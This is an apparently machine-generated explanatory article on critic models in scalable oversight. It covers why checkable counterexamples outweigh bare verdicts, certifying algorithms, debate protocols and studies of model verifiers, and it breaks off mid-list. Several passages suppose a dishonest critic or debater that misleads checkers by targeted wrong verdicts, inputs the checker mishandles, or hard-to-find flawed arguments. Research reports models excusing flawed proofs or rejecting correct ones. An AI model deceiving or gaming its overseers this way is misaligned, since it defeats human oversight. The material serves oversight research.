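# Trusting a critic model's counterexamples more than its overall verdicts

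## What does a critic model return, and which parts can be checked?

A critic model, or critic, is an AI system that looks for faults in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a summary or an answer to a factual question. The work may come from a person, but it often comes from another AI system or from the same model in a different role. Most critics today are large language models that report their findings in prose, and some can also run code to test a suspicion. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early example, in which models critiqued short summaries to help human graders.

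Critic models were originally meant to help people grade other models' output. Much of the training of language models relies on these human ratings, but people miss errors in long or difficult material. A model trained on such ratings may learn to produce work that only looks right. A critic that points out weak places gives the rater a better chance of seeing them.

A critic can also replace the rater. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a score for each attempt guides its further training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The critic reads a problem and a proof, summarises the issues it finds, and gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it contains a fatal error.

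Critics also review finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI built because coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. The reviewer, which drew on an earlier research model named CriticGPT, examines every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool for checking proofs to authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors received a summary of their paper, a list of possible mistakes, often tied to a particular lemma or theorem,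 and a list of minor corrections. One author learned of a simple bug, overlooked for months, that made the whole proof incorrect. The output also contained occasional hallucinations (confident but unfounded statements), which authors had to filter out themselves.

This work is part of scalable oversight, a research programme on methods that let people or weaker models supervise systems whose work they could not fully assess alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasised using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasised supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The same paper finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim seems too strong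 if automated code review counts as such a protocol.

Critique is one of several methods of scalable oversight. Others include debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other, and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most of these methods aim to help a judge find errors. The judge is the person or model that decides about the work after seeing what the critic or debaters produced.

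### A function that returns the wrong maximum

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and an AI system writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function keeps a running maximum and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number, but the starting value is wrong. A critic might return, "Incorrect, 80% sure. The running maximum starts at 0, so a list of negative numbers never replaces it. On [-3, -1] the function returns 0 instead of -1."

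The whole reply is the critique. It opens with the verdict, the critic's overall judgment of the work, followed by an explanation and then a specific input. A verdict can also be a score, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, or a label. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained for competitive programming whose verdict is either "accepted" or one of five types of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that runs too long.

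A reader who acts on the verdict alone has to trust the critic. "Incorrect, 80% sure" gives the reader nothing to check against the program, and the 80% means little unless the reader knows how often the critic has been right when it gave that figure before. The explanation requires less trust but more work, because the reader has to follow the loop and agree that no negative number is greater than 0. That takes a few seconds here but could take a day in a program of several thousand lines.

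Someone can check the input without trusting the critic or understanding the loop. They run the function on [-3, -1], get 0, and see that 0 is not in the list. The result would be the same if the critic had guessed the input at random or explained it wrongly.

Whether [-3, -1] is a fair input depends on the specification, the statement of what the work should do and which inputs it must handle, so running the function can't settle it. If the specification says that the list holds exam scores from 0 to 100, the input doesn't reveal a fault, and the critic has rejected a function that works. The programmer's request for "the largest number in a list" suggests that negative numbers are allowed but doesn't say so explicitly. The empty list is even less clear. The function returns 0 for it, and whether that is a fault depends on what the specification requires for a list with no largest element.

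### The two conditions for a counterexample

The input [-3, -1] is a counterexample, provided that the specification allows it. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give the general form. A claim consists of conditions H and a property P, and it states that everything that meets the conditions has the property:

H(x) ⇒ P(x), for every x.

A counterexample is a single case x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. In the list example, H(x) means "the specification allows the list x" and P(x) means "the function returns the largest element of x".

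The checker, which is the program, person or model that tests the evidence, must establish that the proposed input is valid and that the suspect program fails on it. Sinha and colleagues, who worked with faulty programs from programming contests, tested these two things separately. A validator script confirms that the input obeys the constraints in the problem statement. The checker then runs the suspect program A and a known correct program A\* on the input x\* and looks for a difference, A(x\*) ≠ A\*(x\*). This comparison assumes that every input has exactly one right output, so Sinha and colleagues left out problems that accept several answers. Deng and colleagues kept six such problems in their benchmark and wrote special checking programs for them.

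As in the list example, the critic in *Beyond the Verdict* does not know beforehand whether the program is faulty. It reads the problem and the program, runs any tests it chooses, and submits a verdict, a diagnosis and, for most suspected failures, a short Python script that prints one input. Software that the critic has no access to then checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it. The diagnosis is not scored separately. Deng and colleagues treat a working input as a checkable stand-in for a good diagnosis, but they note that it does not prove every statement in the diagnosis. A failure to find an input also does not prove that the program is correct.

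The same definition applies in mathematics. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook example of the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable. The absolute value function f(x) = |x| is continuous, so it meets the condition, but it has no derivative at 0, so it lacks the property. A much harder case has the same structure. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant always has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge published a counterexample in three dimensions, which he credited to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map's determinant is -2 everywhere, as the condition requires, but the map sends three different points to (-1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot have an inverse. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm both facts.

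### Kinds of evidence

A counterexample is one kind of witness, which is evidence of a fault that a checker can test without judging the whole work or trusting the critic. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly this sense in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, and require that a local excerpt of the answer be enough for the test. Their examples include failing tests, algebraic errors in a single step and internal contradictions. They allow the checker three results (upheld, rejected and unresolved), and stress that some domains, such as those with subjective evaluation, may offer no witnesses.

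An input that a computer can run, such as [-3, -1], is the kind of evidence that leaves the fewest questions open after a successful check. Once the program has failed on it, the only questions left are whether the specification permits the input and whether the checker's expected answer is correct.

In mathematics there is often nothing to execute, but a critic can write a formal disproof for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The model in *Learning to Disprove* first proposes an example informally, then writes a proof about it for Lean to check. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check single steps of longer proofs. In one case, a proof concludes that a = 4/3 from the equations 12a - 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and Lean confirms that a does not equal 4/3. Doubling the second equation and adding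 it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The paper's commentary makes an arithmetic error and gives 30a = 24 and a = 4/5, but the disproof does not depend on the commentary.

A machine-checked disproof leaves open whether the formal statement matches the original claim. Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, as Wang and colleagues warn, and the translation from ordinary language may have dropped an assumption or reversed an implication.

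A located error is a claim that one named step or line is wrong, with the reason. To check it, a person or a model has to read the step and judge it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a human expert's assessment of a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 9 of the proof concludes that the only stationary curve (one whose length does not change, to first order, under small deformations that keep the area fixed) is the shortest, without first showing that a shortest curve exists. To confirm the error, a reader has to know that being stationary is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient, and has to check that no earlier step supplies the missing argument. The same expert found a sign error in step 5 but marked it as recoverable, so a located error can be real even when a small repair would fix the proof.

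When a critic disputes a factual claim, its evidence is usually a quoted source. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1931, and the critic quotes a city record that gives 1932. A checker can confirm that the record exists and contains those words. It is harder to confirm that the record is about the same bridge. The record may also be wrong, and the checker can't discover that by reading the answer.

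The weakest case is a bare explanation, such as "the loop mishandles some inputs". It may well be true, but it doesn't count as a witness because it doesn't point to a specific input or line, so the only way to test it is to assess the function from scratch.

### False alarms and misses

A critic raises a false alarm when it rejects correct work or reports a fault that isn't there. A miss occurs when it accepts faulty work or overlooks a real fault. The two rates have different denominators. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge 350 olympiad proofs directly, it rejected 33 of the 153 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, and accepted 8 of the 197 faulty ones, a miss rate of 4.1%.

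A critic can reach the right verdict but cite a fault that does not exist. For example, it might correctly reject the list function but claim that "the loop skips the last element" when it doesn't. A study that scores only verdicts will count this as a success. Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight researchers have mostly scored accept-or-reject decisions and focused far less on whether the judge identified the real problem.

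How much each kind of error matters depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic during training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They chose to let the reviewer that programmers see miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time.

Researchers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, so comparing published figures requires checking which sense each paper uses. Some count finding a fault as the positive result and others count acceptance, so a low false-positive rate may mean that a critic seldom rejects good work or that it seldom accepts bad work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) states its choice beside each term. Kong and colleagues use both senses in one paper, one in their error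 analysis and the other in the instructions for the model that grades critiques.

| Source | What "false positive" refers to | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | flagging a correct proof as incorrect | false alarm |
| *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* | rejecting a valid proof | false alarm |
| Kong and colleagues, grading instructions | reporting an error that does not match the experts' findings | false alarm |
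| Kong and colleagues, error analysis | accepting a proof that contains an error | miss |
| Deng and colleagues | accepting a faulty program | miss |
| Shao and colleagues | declaring an incorrect proof valid | miss |

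## Why should a counterexample count for more than a verdict?

A verdict is only as reliable as the critic that gives it. The critic's record on similar programs becomes a poor guide to its reliability when the programs get harder or the developer releases a new version. A good record also doesn't protect against a dishonest critic, which could be accurate on routine cases and wrong on the few that matter.

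A counterexample that has passed a check does not depend on the critic in this way. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The work carries a universal claim, for instance that a program returns the right output for every allowed input.
2. A single allowed input with a wrong output makes that claim false.
3. A checker can establish that the input is allowed and that the output is wrong without relying on the critic.
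4. The work is therefore faulty, and no premise concerned the critic's skill or honesty.

The reader still has to trust the checker and the specification it works from. If the checker is sound, meaning it never passes an invalid witness, a careless critic can waste the reader's time with bad suggestions but can't cause a wrong rejection.

The list [-3, -1] shows that the function `largest` is wrong, but no number of lists could show that it is right unless they covered every allowed input. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of programs that justify their own results, cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Accepting a critic's verdict of "correct" therefore requires trusting the critic, unless a proof comes with the verdict.

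A bare "incorrect" is also hard to refute. It means that the program fails on some allowed input, so anyone who disagrees has to prove that the program works on every allowed input. If the critic names an input, running the program once on that input can show that the critic was wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 solutions are faulty, and that a critic rejects 85% of the faulty solutions and 15% of the correct ones. It then rejects 255 faulty solutions and 105 correct ones, so a rejected solution has a 255/360, or 71%, chance of being faulty.

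Now suppose the critic has to supply a witness. It finds a valid one for 60% of the faulty solutions, and the checker accepts a bogus one for 1% of the correct solutions. That gives 180 faulty solutions and 7 correct ones with an accepted witness, so a solution with an accepted witness has a 180/187 chance of being faulty, or about 96%.

Both results come from Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of solutions that are faulty, s the share of faulty solutions that receive a positive finding (a rejection or a passed witness), and f the share of correct solutions that receive one. Then

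P(faulty | finding) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

A finding multiplies the odds of a fault by s/f. This ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, for the verdict and 0.60/0.01, or 60, for the witness. The witness's ratio is over ten times larger, even though the critic finds a witness for fewer of the faulty solutions than it rejects, because so few correct solutions receive a passed witness. The gap widens when faults are rare. If only 5% of the solutions are faulty, the chance of a fault is 23% after a rejection and 76% after a passed witness.

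The advantage shrinks as the checker gets worse. The other figures in the table are unchanged, with 30% of solutions faulty and valid witnesses for 60% of those.

| Correct solutions for which a bogus witness passes | Chance that a solution with a passed witness is faulty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 56% |

At about 10.6% the witness is worth exactly as much as the verdict, and beyond that it is worth less.

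The critic's behaviour still affects these figures, because f depends on how often the critic submits a bogus witness for correct work and how often the checker passes one. If the critic submits one for 20% of correct solutions and the checker passes 5% of bogus witnesses, f is 1%, as in the example. If the critic submits one for every correct solution, f rises to 5%. With ten independent attempts per correct solution, f would reach 40%, and a passed witness would leave only a 39% chance of a fault if the rate for faulty solutions stayed at 60%. A dishonest critic could raise f further by searching for a kind of input that the checker handles wrongly. Anyone who cannot vouch for the critic should therefore limit its attempts and consider how the checker would handle the most misleading evidence a critic could submit, as well as typical mistakes.

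### Certificates and certifying algorithms

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Finding such a choice can take a very long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula.

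If a program runs quickly and a quick test can tell right outputs from wrong ones, then whether the program fails on some allowed input of limited length is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. The certificate here is the failing input. A certificate that the program never fails on such inputs is harder to obtain. As *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* explains, many satisfiability solvers support the answer "unsatisfiable" with a proof that another program can check step by step. But nobody can guarantee that the proof will be short. If short proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

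Model checkers, which systematically explore the states a program or circuit can reach, had the same imbalance. When a check fails, most of these tools return a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) calls this sequence a "certificate of badness", because anyone can replay it on the program without relying on the tool. Successful checks came with no such certificate, so the paper proposes having the tool produce a proof for them too. The survey on self-certification lists the ability to produce counterexamples among the main reasons model checking was widely adopted.

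Computer scientists have also developed ways to check a program's answer one run at a time. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) treats a checker as a second program that runs after the first and may call it again on other inputs. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), if the original program is right on all inputs, the checker must output the correct answer with high probability. If the program's answer to the current input is wrong, the checker must, again with high probability, either report a failure or output the correct answer. Substituting a claimed solution back into its equation is a good check, unlike repeating the same calculation, where the same bug would produce the same mistake.

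A checker of this kind works on programs that return only an answer, but *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that the repeated calls can make checking slower than the original computation. A certifying algorithm avoids this problem by returning evidence along with its answer. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, and a simple checker uses all three to confirm that y is right. Their introductory example tests whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If the answer is "yes", the witness is the colouring. If it is "no", the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, since colours can't alternate all the way around such a loop. The user needn't know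 how the program found the loop, or why a network that fails the test always contains one.

The approach owes much to a bug in LEDA, a software library of graph and geometry algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a test for whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. Two years later a researcher sent the project's leaders, Mehlhorn and Näher, a network that the test had classed as non-planar and a drawing of it with no crossings. The drawing proved the answer wrong at once, although Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. The program already supplied a planar layout whenever it answered "planar", but it gave no evidence for the answer "non-planar", which was where the error occurred.

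When later versions of LEDA reported that a network was "non-planar", they also returned a part of it that cannot be drawn flat. One of the two possible patterns is five points that are all linked to one another, directly or through intermediate points. A short proof shows that this pattern is not planar. By Euler's formula, a flat drawing with 5 points and 10 links would have 7 regions. But each region touches at least 3 links and each link touches at most 2 regions, so there can be no more than 6. McConnell and colleagues think it is as important for the user to be able to follow such an argument as it is for the checker to be simple.

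Even a simple checker can contain mistakes. LEDA's developers needed 15 pages to present their algorithm and code for maximum matching, which selects as many links in a network as possible without any two sharing an endpoint. The checker fitted on one page. When Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) tried to prove that checker correct in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, they discovered that it never tested whether the selected links were part of the network. A faulty program could have returned links that didn't exist and still passed. They later proved checkers correct for matching and two other graph problems, which was feasible at the time, although verifying the full algorithms was not.

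A critic that returns "incorrect" with a counterexample resembles a certifying algorithm, which returns a checkable witness with each answer, except that the critic has no witness for "correct". As the LEDA checker shows, we still have to trust the program that checks the witness. But that program is usually much smaller than the critic, and one careful inspection of it can serve every critic that submits the same kind of witness, because the specification alone determines which witnesses are valid.

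### Fields that lack witnesses

The argument applies only where faulty work has witnesses. Marro and colleagues call a task domain witness-admitting if incorrect answers have witnesses that a verifier can confirm from a local excerpt of the answer. They also require the verifier to be sound, which corresponds to the 0% row in the table above. An upheld witness then proves that the answer is wrong. Mathematics and programming come close to meeting this definition, but many other fields do not.

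Marro and colleagues name one exception within mathematics itself. Suppose the answer to a problem is that a number with some property exists, with no example given. A critic can't refute this with a single number, because it would have to show that every number lacks the property. The critic can still find an invalid step in the supporting argument, but the statement might be true anyway.

Claims about averages and probabilities cause a similar difficulty. One patient whose blood pressure rose does not contradict the claim that a drug lowers it on average, and a dry day does not prove a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong. On questions of taste, a critic can point to the passage that makes a story dull, but no check will settle the matter for a reader who enjoyed it. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work for ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis.

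Most real documents mix claims that can be refuted with evidence a checker can confirm and claims that can't. A policy report may contain a sum that doesn't add up, and a checker can confirm that error even if nobody can confirm that the recommendation is unwise. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular claim can be refuted this way than to ask the same of a whole field.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

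Some claims that start with no short witness gain one when two opposing systems argue about them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue before a human judge, rewarding each for winning. They proposed this partly because a flaw reported by a critic may itself be hard to judge. The report may have its own flaw, which someone must point out, and so on. In a debate, the agents continue this exchange until they reach a statement that the judge can assess.

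One of their examples is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some limit. For a small version, take the numbers from 1 to 16, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one agent, Alice, claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the upper half, which has only two. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second claim. After two more divisions, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her totals add up and that 15 is 3 × 5.

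Halving a range of 2ⁿ numbers n times leaves one number to check, so a judge who could never count the primes in a huge range can still settle a dispute about the count. If Alice gives the true total, she can divide it truthfully between the halves every time, and Bob never has a false half to point out.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity classes, as an analogy for human judges. A judge who can check a witness can settle problems in NP. If both sides of a debate play optimally, and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Whether debate works in practice depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter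 for each setting.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents revealed selected pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them, and Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. Because the pixels had this main property of a witness, the experiment is only weak evidence that debates in prose would bring the same gains.

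The theory also placed no limit on the agents' computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know the true count for each half, which becomes impractical when the range is very large. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computation. In the simplest one, A writes out every step of its work, B names the location of a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that location. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater does roughly T log T work, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of T.

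Here a located error gets the same kind of support as a counterexample, since one check decides the dispute and the verifier doesn't have to trust B. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The reasoning must exist as a written record of polynomial length that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that very capable systems may perform computations that have no such record.
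- The debaters must be able to predict accurately how people would judge each step.
- Human judgement must be reliable on the disputed step. The protocols allow for random variation between judges, but it is an open problem how to handle judges who are consistently wrong about certain questions.
- When judgements do vary, small errors must not build up. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K·ε. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

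To illustrate varying judgements, they imagine an AI system that reviews studies of caffeine and learning. A excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If B objects, human raters need to check only that study, not the rest of the review, and A wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for computations of this kind, so an opponent may not always be necessary. It also notes the main difficulty in recent work on debate, which is that a dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

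### When witnesses are hard to find

A critic may be able to tell that a program is wrong and still fail to find an input that breaks it. Sinha and colleagues found in early 2025 that models could be much better at solving contest problems than at breaking faulty solutions. Evidence can also take longer to produce than a bare answer. LEDA's first certifying test for non-planar networks took quadratic time in the size of the network, while the version without evidence took linear time, and the developers needed some years to close the gap.

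Because of these difficulties, a critic supplies strong evidence less often, but they don't weaken a counterexample that the critic has already found and a checker has confirmed. The input [-3, -1] counts just as heavily against `largest` even if the critic needed a thousand attempts to find it, or finds no counterexample for most other faulty programs.

With an imperfect checker, the critic's success rate matters somewhat, because bogus witnesses make up a larger share of those that pass when valid ones are scarce. If the critic in the worked example found valid witnesses for 6% of the faulty solutions instead of 60%, and bogus ones still passed for 1% of the correct solutions, the chance that a passed witness indicates a real fault would drop from 96% to 72%. That is almost the same as for the verdict. A critic that seldom finds a valid witness therefore needs a stricter checker than one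 that often does.

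## Is one alleged error easier to judge than a whole solution?

A critic's claim to have found a specific error usually can't be checked mechanically. It therefore deserves more weight than the critic's overall verdict only if judges assess single errors more reliably than whole solutions.

### How accurate are whole-solution verdicts?

In the earlier worked example, a hypothetical critic rejected 85% of faulty solutions and 15% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it rejects and the share of correct ones it accepts, is 85%. A critic that guesses, or that gives every solution the same verdict, scores 50%.

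On competition mathematics, the best models in recent studies do about as well as this imaginary critic. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark every step of 200 solutions that three leading models had written for recent olympiad problems. They then asked 29 models to mark the same steps, and counted a solution as rejected if the model marked any step as wrong. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 78.2% and the older GPT-4.1 58.9%. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three other sets of olympiad proofs, and their averages ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

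Human graders still agree with one another more closely than models agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions and had two experts grade each from 0 to 7. The experts' grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The experts scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, which was higher than any of the 20 models scored against them.

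Grading a proof is easier with a reference proof and a grading scheme. In Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap open models given both matched much more expensive ones. Even so, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap judges all passed.

Research mathematics often has no reference proof to consult. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 model-written proofs of research-level lemmas, all of which a model judge had accepted. They agreed with the judge on 67% to 83% of the proofs, depending on which model wrote them.

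### Can a model judge what it can solve?

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) found that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they overlooked small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy.

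Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged the reasoning while leaving the answer intact, for instance by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps or making the argument circular. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When they graded the damaged solutions, the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected a problem in 83.4% of them, and GPT-5 did so in 51.6%. The models often worked out the answer themselves, found that it matched, and then overlooked or excused the flawed reasoning.

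One of the damaged solutions concerned a collection of 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gave the answer as 20 trucks, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that the student never wrote. Naik and colleagues saw the same behavior in a smaller model, which supplied a missing justification instead of reporting that the proof lacked one.

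People showed a much smaller gap than the models between solving problems and catching errors. The 195 participants recruited by Sun and colleagues solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions. Like the models, they did little better than chance when a step was missing, so some of the models' failures may reflect disagreement about how much detail a solution needs.

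Pandit and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that verifying is easier than solving. They had three models check their own olympiad solutions, then compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it judged correctly. The second share was almost always higher. But a model that approved all its own steps would have scored the same on both measures, because its approvals would be right wherever its steps were. To score higher at checking, a model only had to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

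The problems also differed in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72 in the *Hard2Verify* experiment, so it had plenty of room to do better at checking than at solving. The models that Sun and colleagues tested had almost none. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither supports assuming that a strong solver will be a reliable critic.

### Are models too lenient or too strict?

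Most of these studies found that models were too lenient. The weaker models in the *Hard2Verify* tests marked nearly every step as correct. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team behind the MathArena platform, uses the lowest of three model judges' scores when the three roughly agree, because in the team's experience such judges "tend to be overly generous". But GPT-5.4 was too strict in the test by Wang and colleagues, with a false-alarm rate far higher than its miss rate.

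The instructions given to the model explain part of the disagreement. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts on every model. One, which required a strict step-by-step evaluation, reduced misses to nearly zero for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3% with this prompt. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model checking a proof line by line can miss how a later part of the argument resolves an apparent problem.

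In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models accepted correct answers less often as the problems got harder, probably because many models worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong.

How often the models caught wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak models tended to contain contradictions, while those from strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Approval from a critic that catches only 17% of faulty solutions is weak evidence that a solution is correct.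 If 30% of the solutions are faulty, approval lowers the chance of a fault only to 26%, even if the critic never rejects a correct solution.

The relationship between critic and author also has an effect. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more often a solution is correct if a critic has accepted it:

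gain = (share of accepted solutions that are correct) − (share of all solutions that are correct).

The critic in the worked example accepts 595 of the 700 correct solutions and 45 of the 300 faulty ones. About 93% of the solutions it accepts are correct, compared with 70% of all solutions, so the gain is 23 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model judged its own solutions and the largest when it judged solutions from an unrelated model family. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. This is a problem for developers, who often use the same model to write solutions and judge them.

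### Two wrong verdicts in ProofCouncil

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it in repeated rounds. The critic normally keeps a memory of earlier rounds, but the system accepts a proof only after a fresh critic without that memory also approves it.

Schmitt and colleagues entered the system in the second round of First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems with no published solutions. Expert referees judged six of its submissions correct or needing only minor revisions. On almost every problem, the critic helped stop the system from accepting an incorrect proof. On problem 10, the critic with a memory approved seven intermediate versions, and a fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees also found that proof incomplete.

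The critic's verdict was wrong on two problems. On problem 8 it accepted a proof that the referees rejected for relying on a technical assertion that the cited references didn't prove. On problem 3 it rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees considered the final version correct apart from minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the submission for problem 8 again. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed its assessment to major revisions after it was given a human solution, and agreed that the central assertion was unproved after it was given the referees' reports. The model had underestimated how serious the problem was, and its first verdict alone would not have shown that it had partly found the weak point.

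ProofCouncil could also send questions to a separate agent that ran mathematical software. In several cases this agent found counterexamples to claims in a draft or otherwise showed that they failed. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the agent was most useful when the discussion produced concrete claims it could check independently.

### Finding an error and checking one

A critic does worse when it has to name an error than when it only has to give a verdict. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step, its balanced accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 89.7% for whole solutions. The scoring explains part of this drop, because a model got no credit if it correctly detected an error but named the wrong step. GPT-5 improved to 76.7% when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong as its answer.

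A more thorough search can find many more errors, but it can also raise more false alarms. Naik and colleagues developed 12 prompts that told a model to look for different kinds of trouble, such as misused theorems or gaps that needed repair. Together, the prompts led an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to nearly all the errors in 140 faulty proofs. But individual prompts also made the model reject up to 37.3% of the correct proofs, so none of them could serve as a judge without a way to filter out invalid complaints.

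Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate the two tasks. Their method, OSVerify, uses a proposer that looks for as many possible errors as it can and a validator that examines each one on its own. They expected the validator's task to be easier, just as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The method has five steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts at a suitable point, then splits each part again. It stops at a set depth or when a part is too small to divide. With the usual depth of two, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its two parts and their four subdivisions.
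2. The proposer examines each piece, with the problem and the full solution still in view. For every error it suspects, it has to quote the text, explain why the step fails and say how the failure undermines the result.
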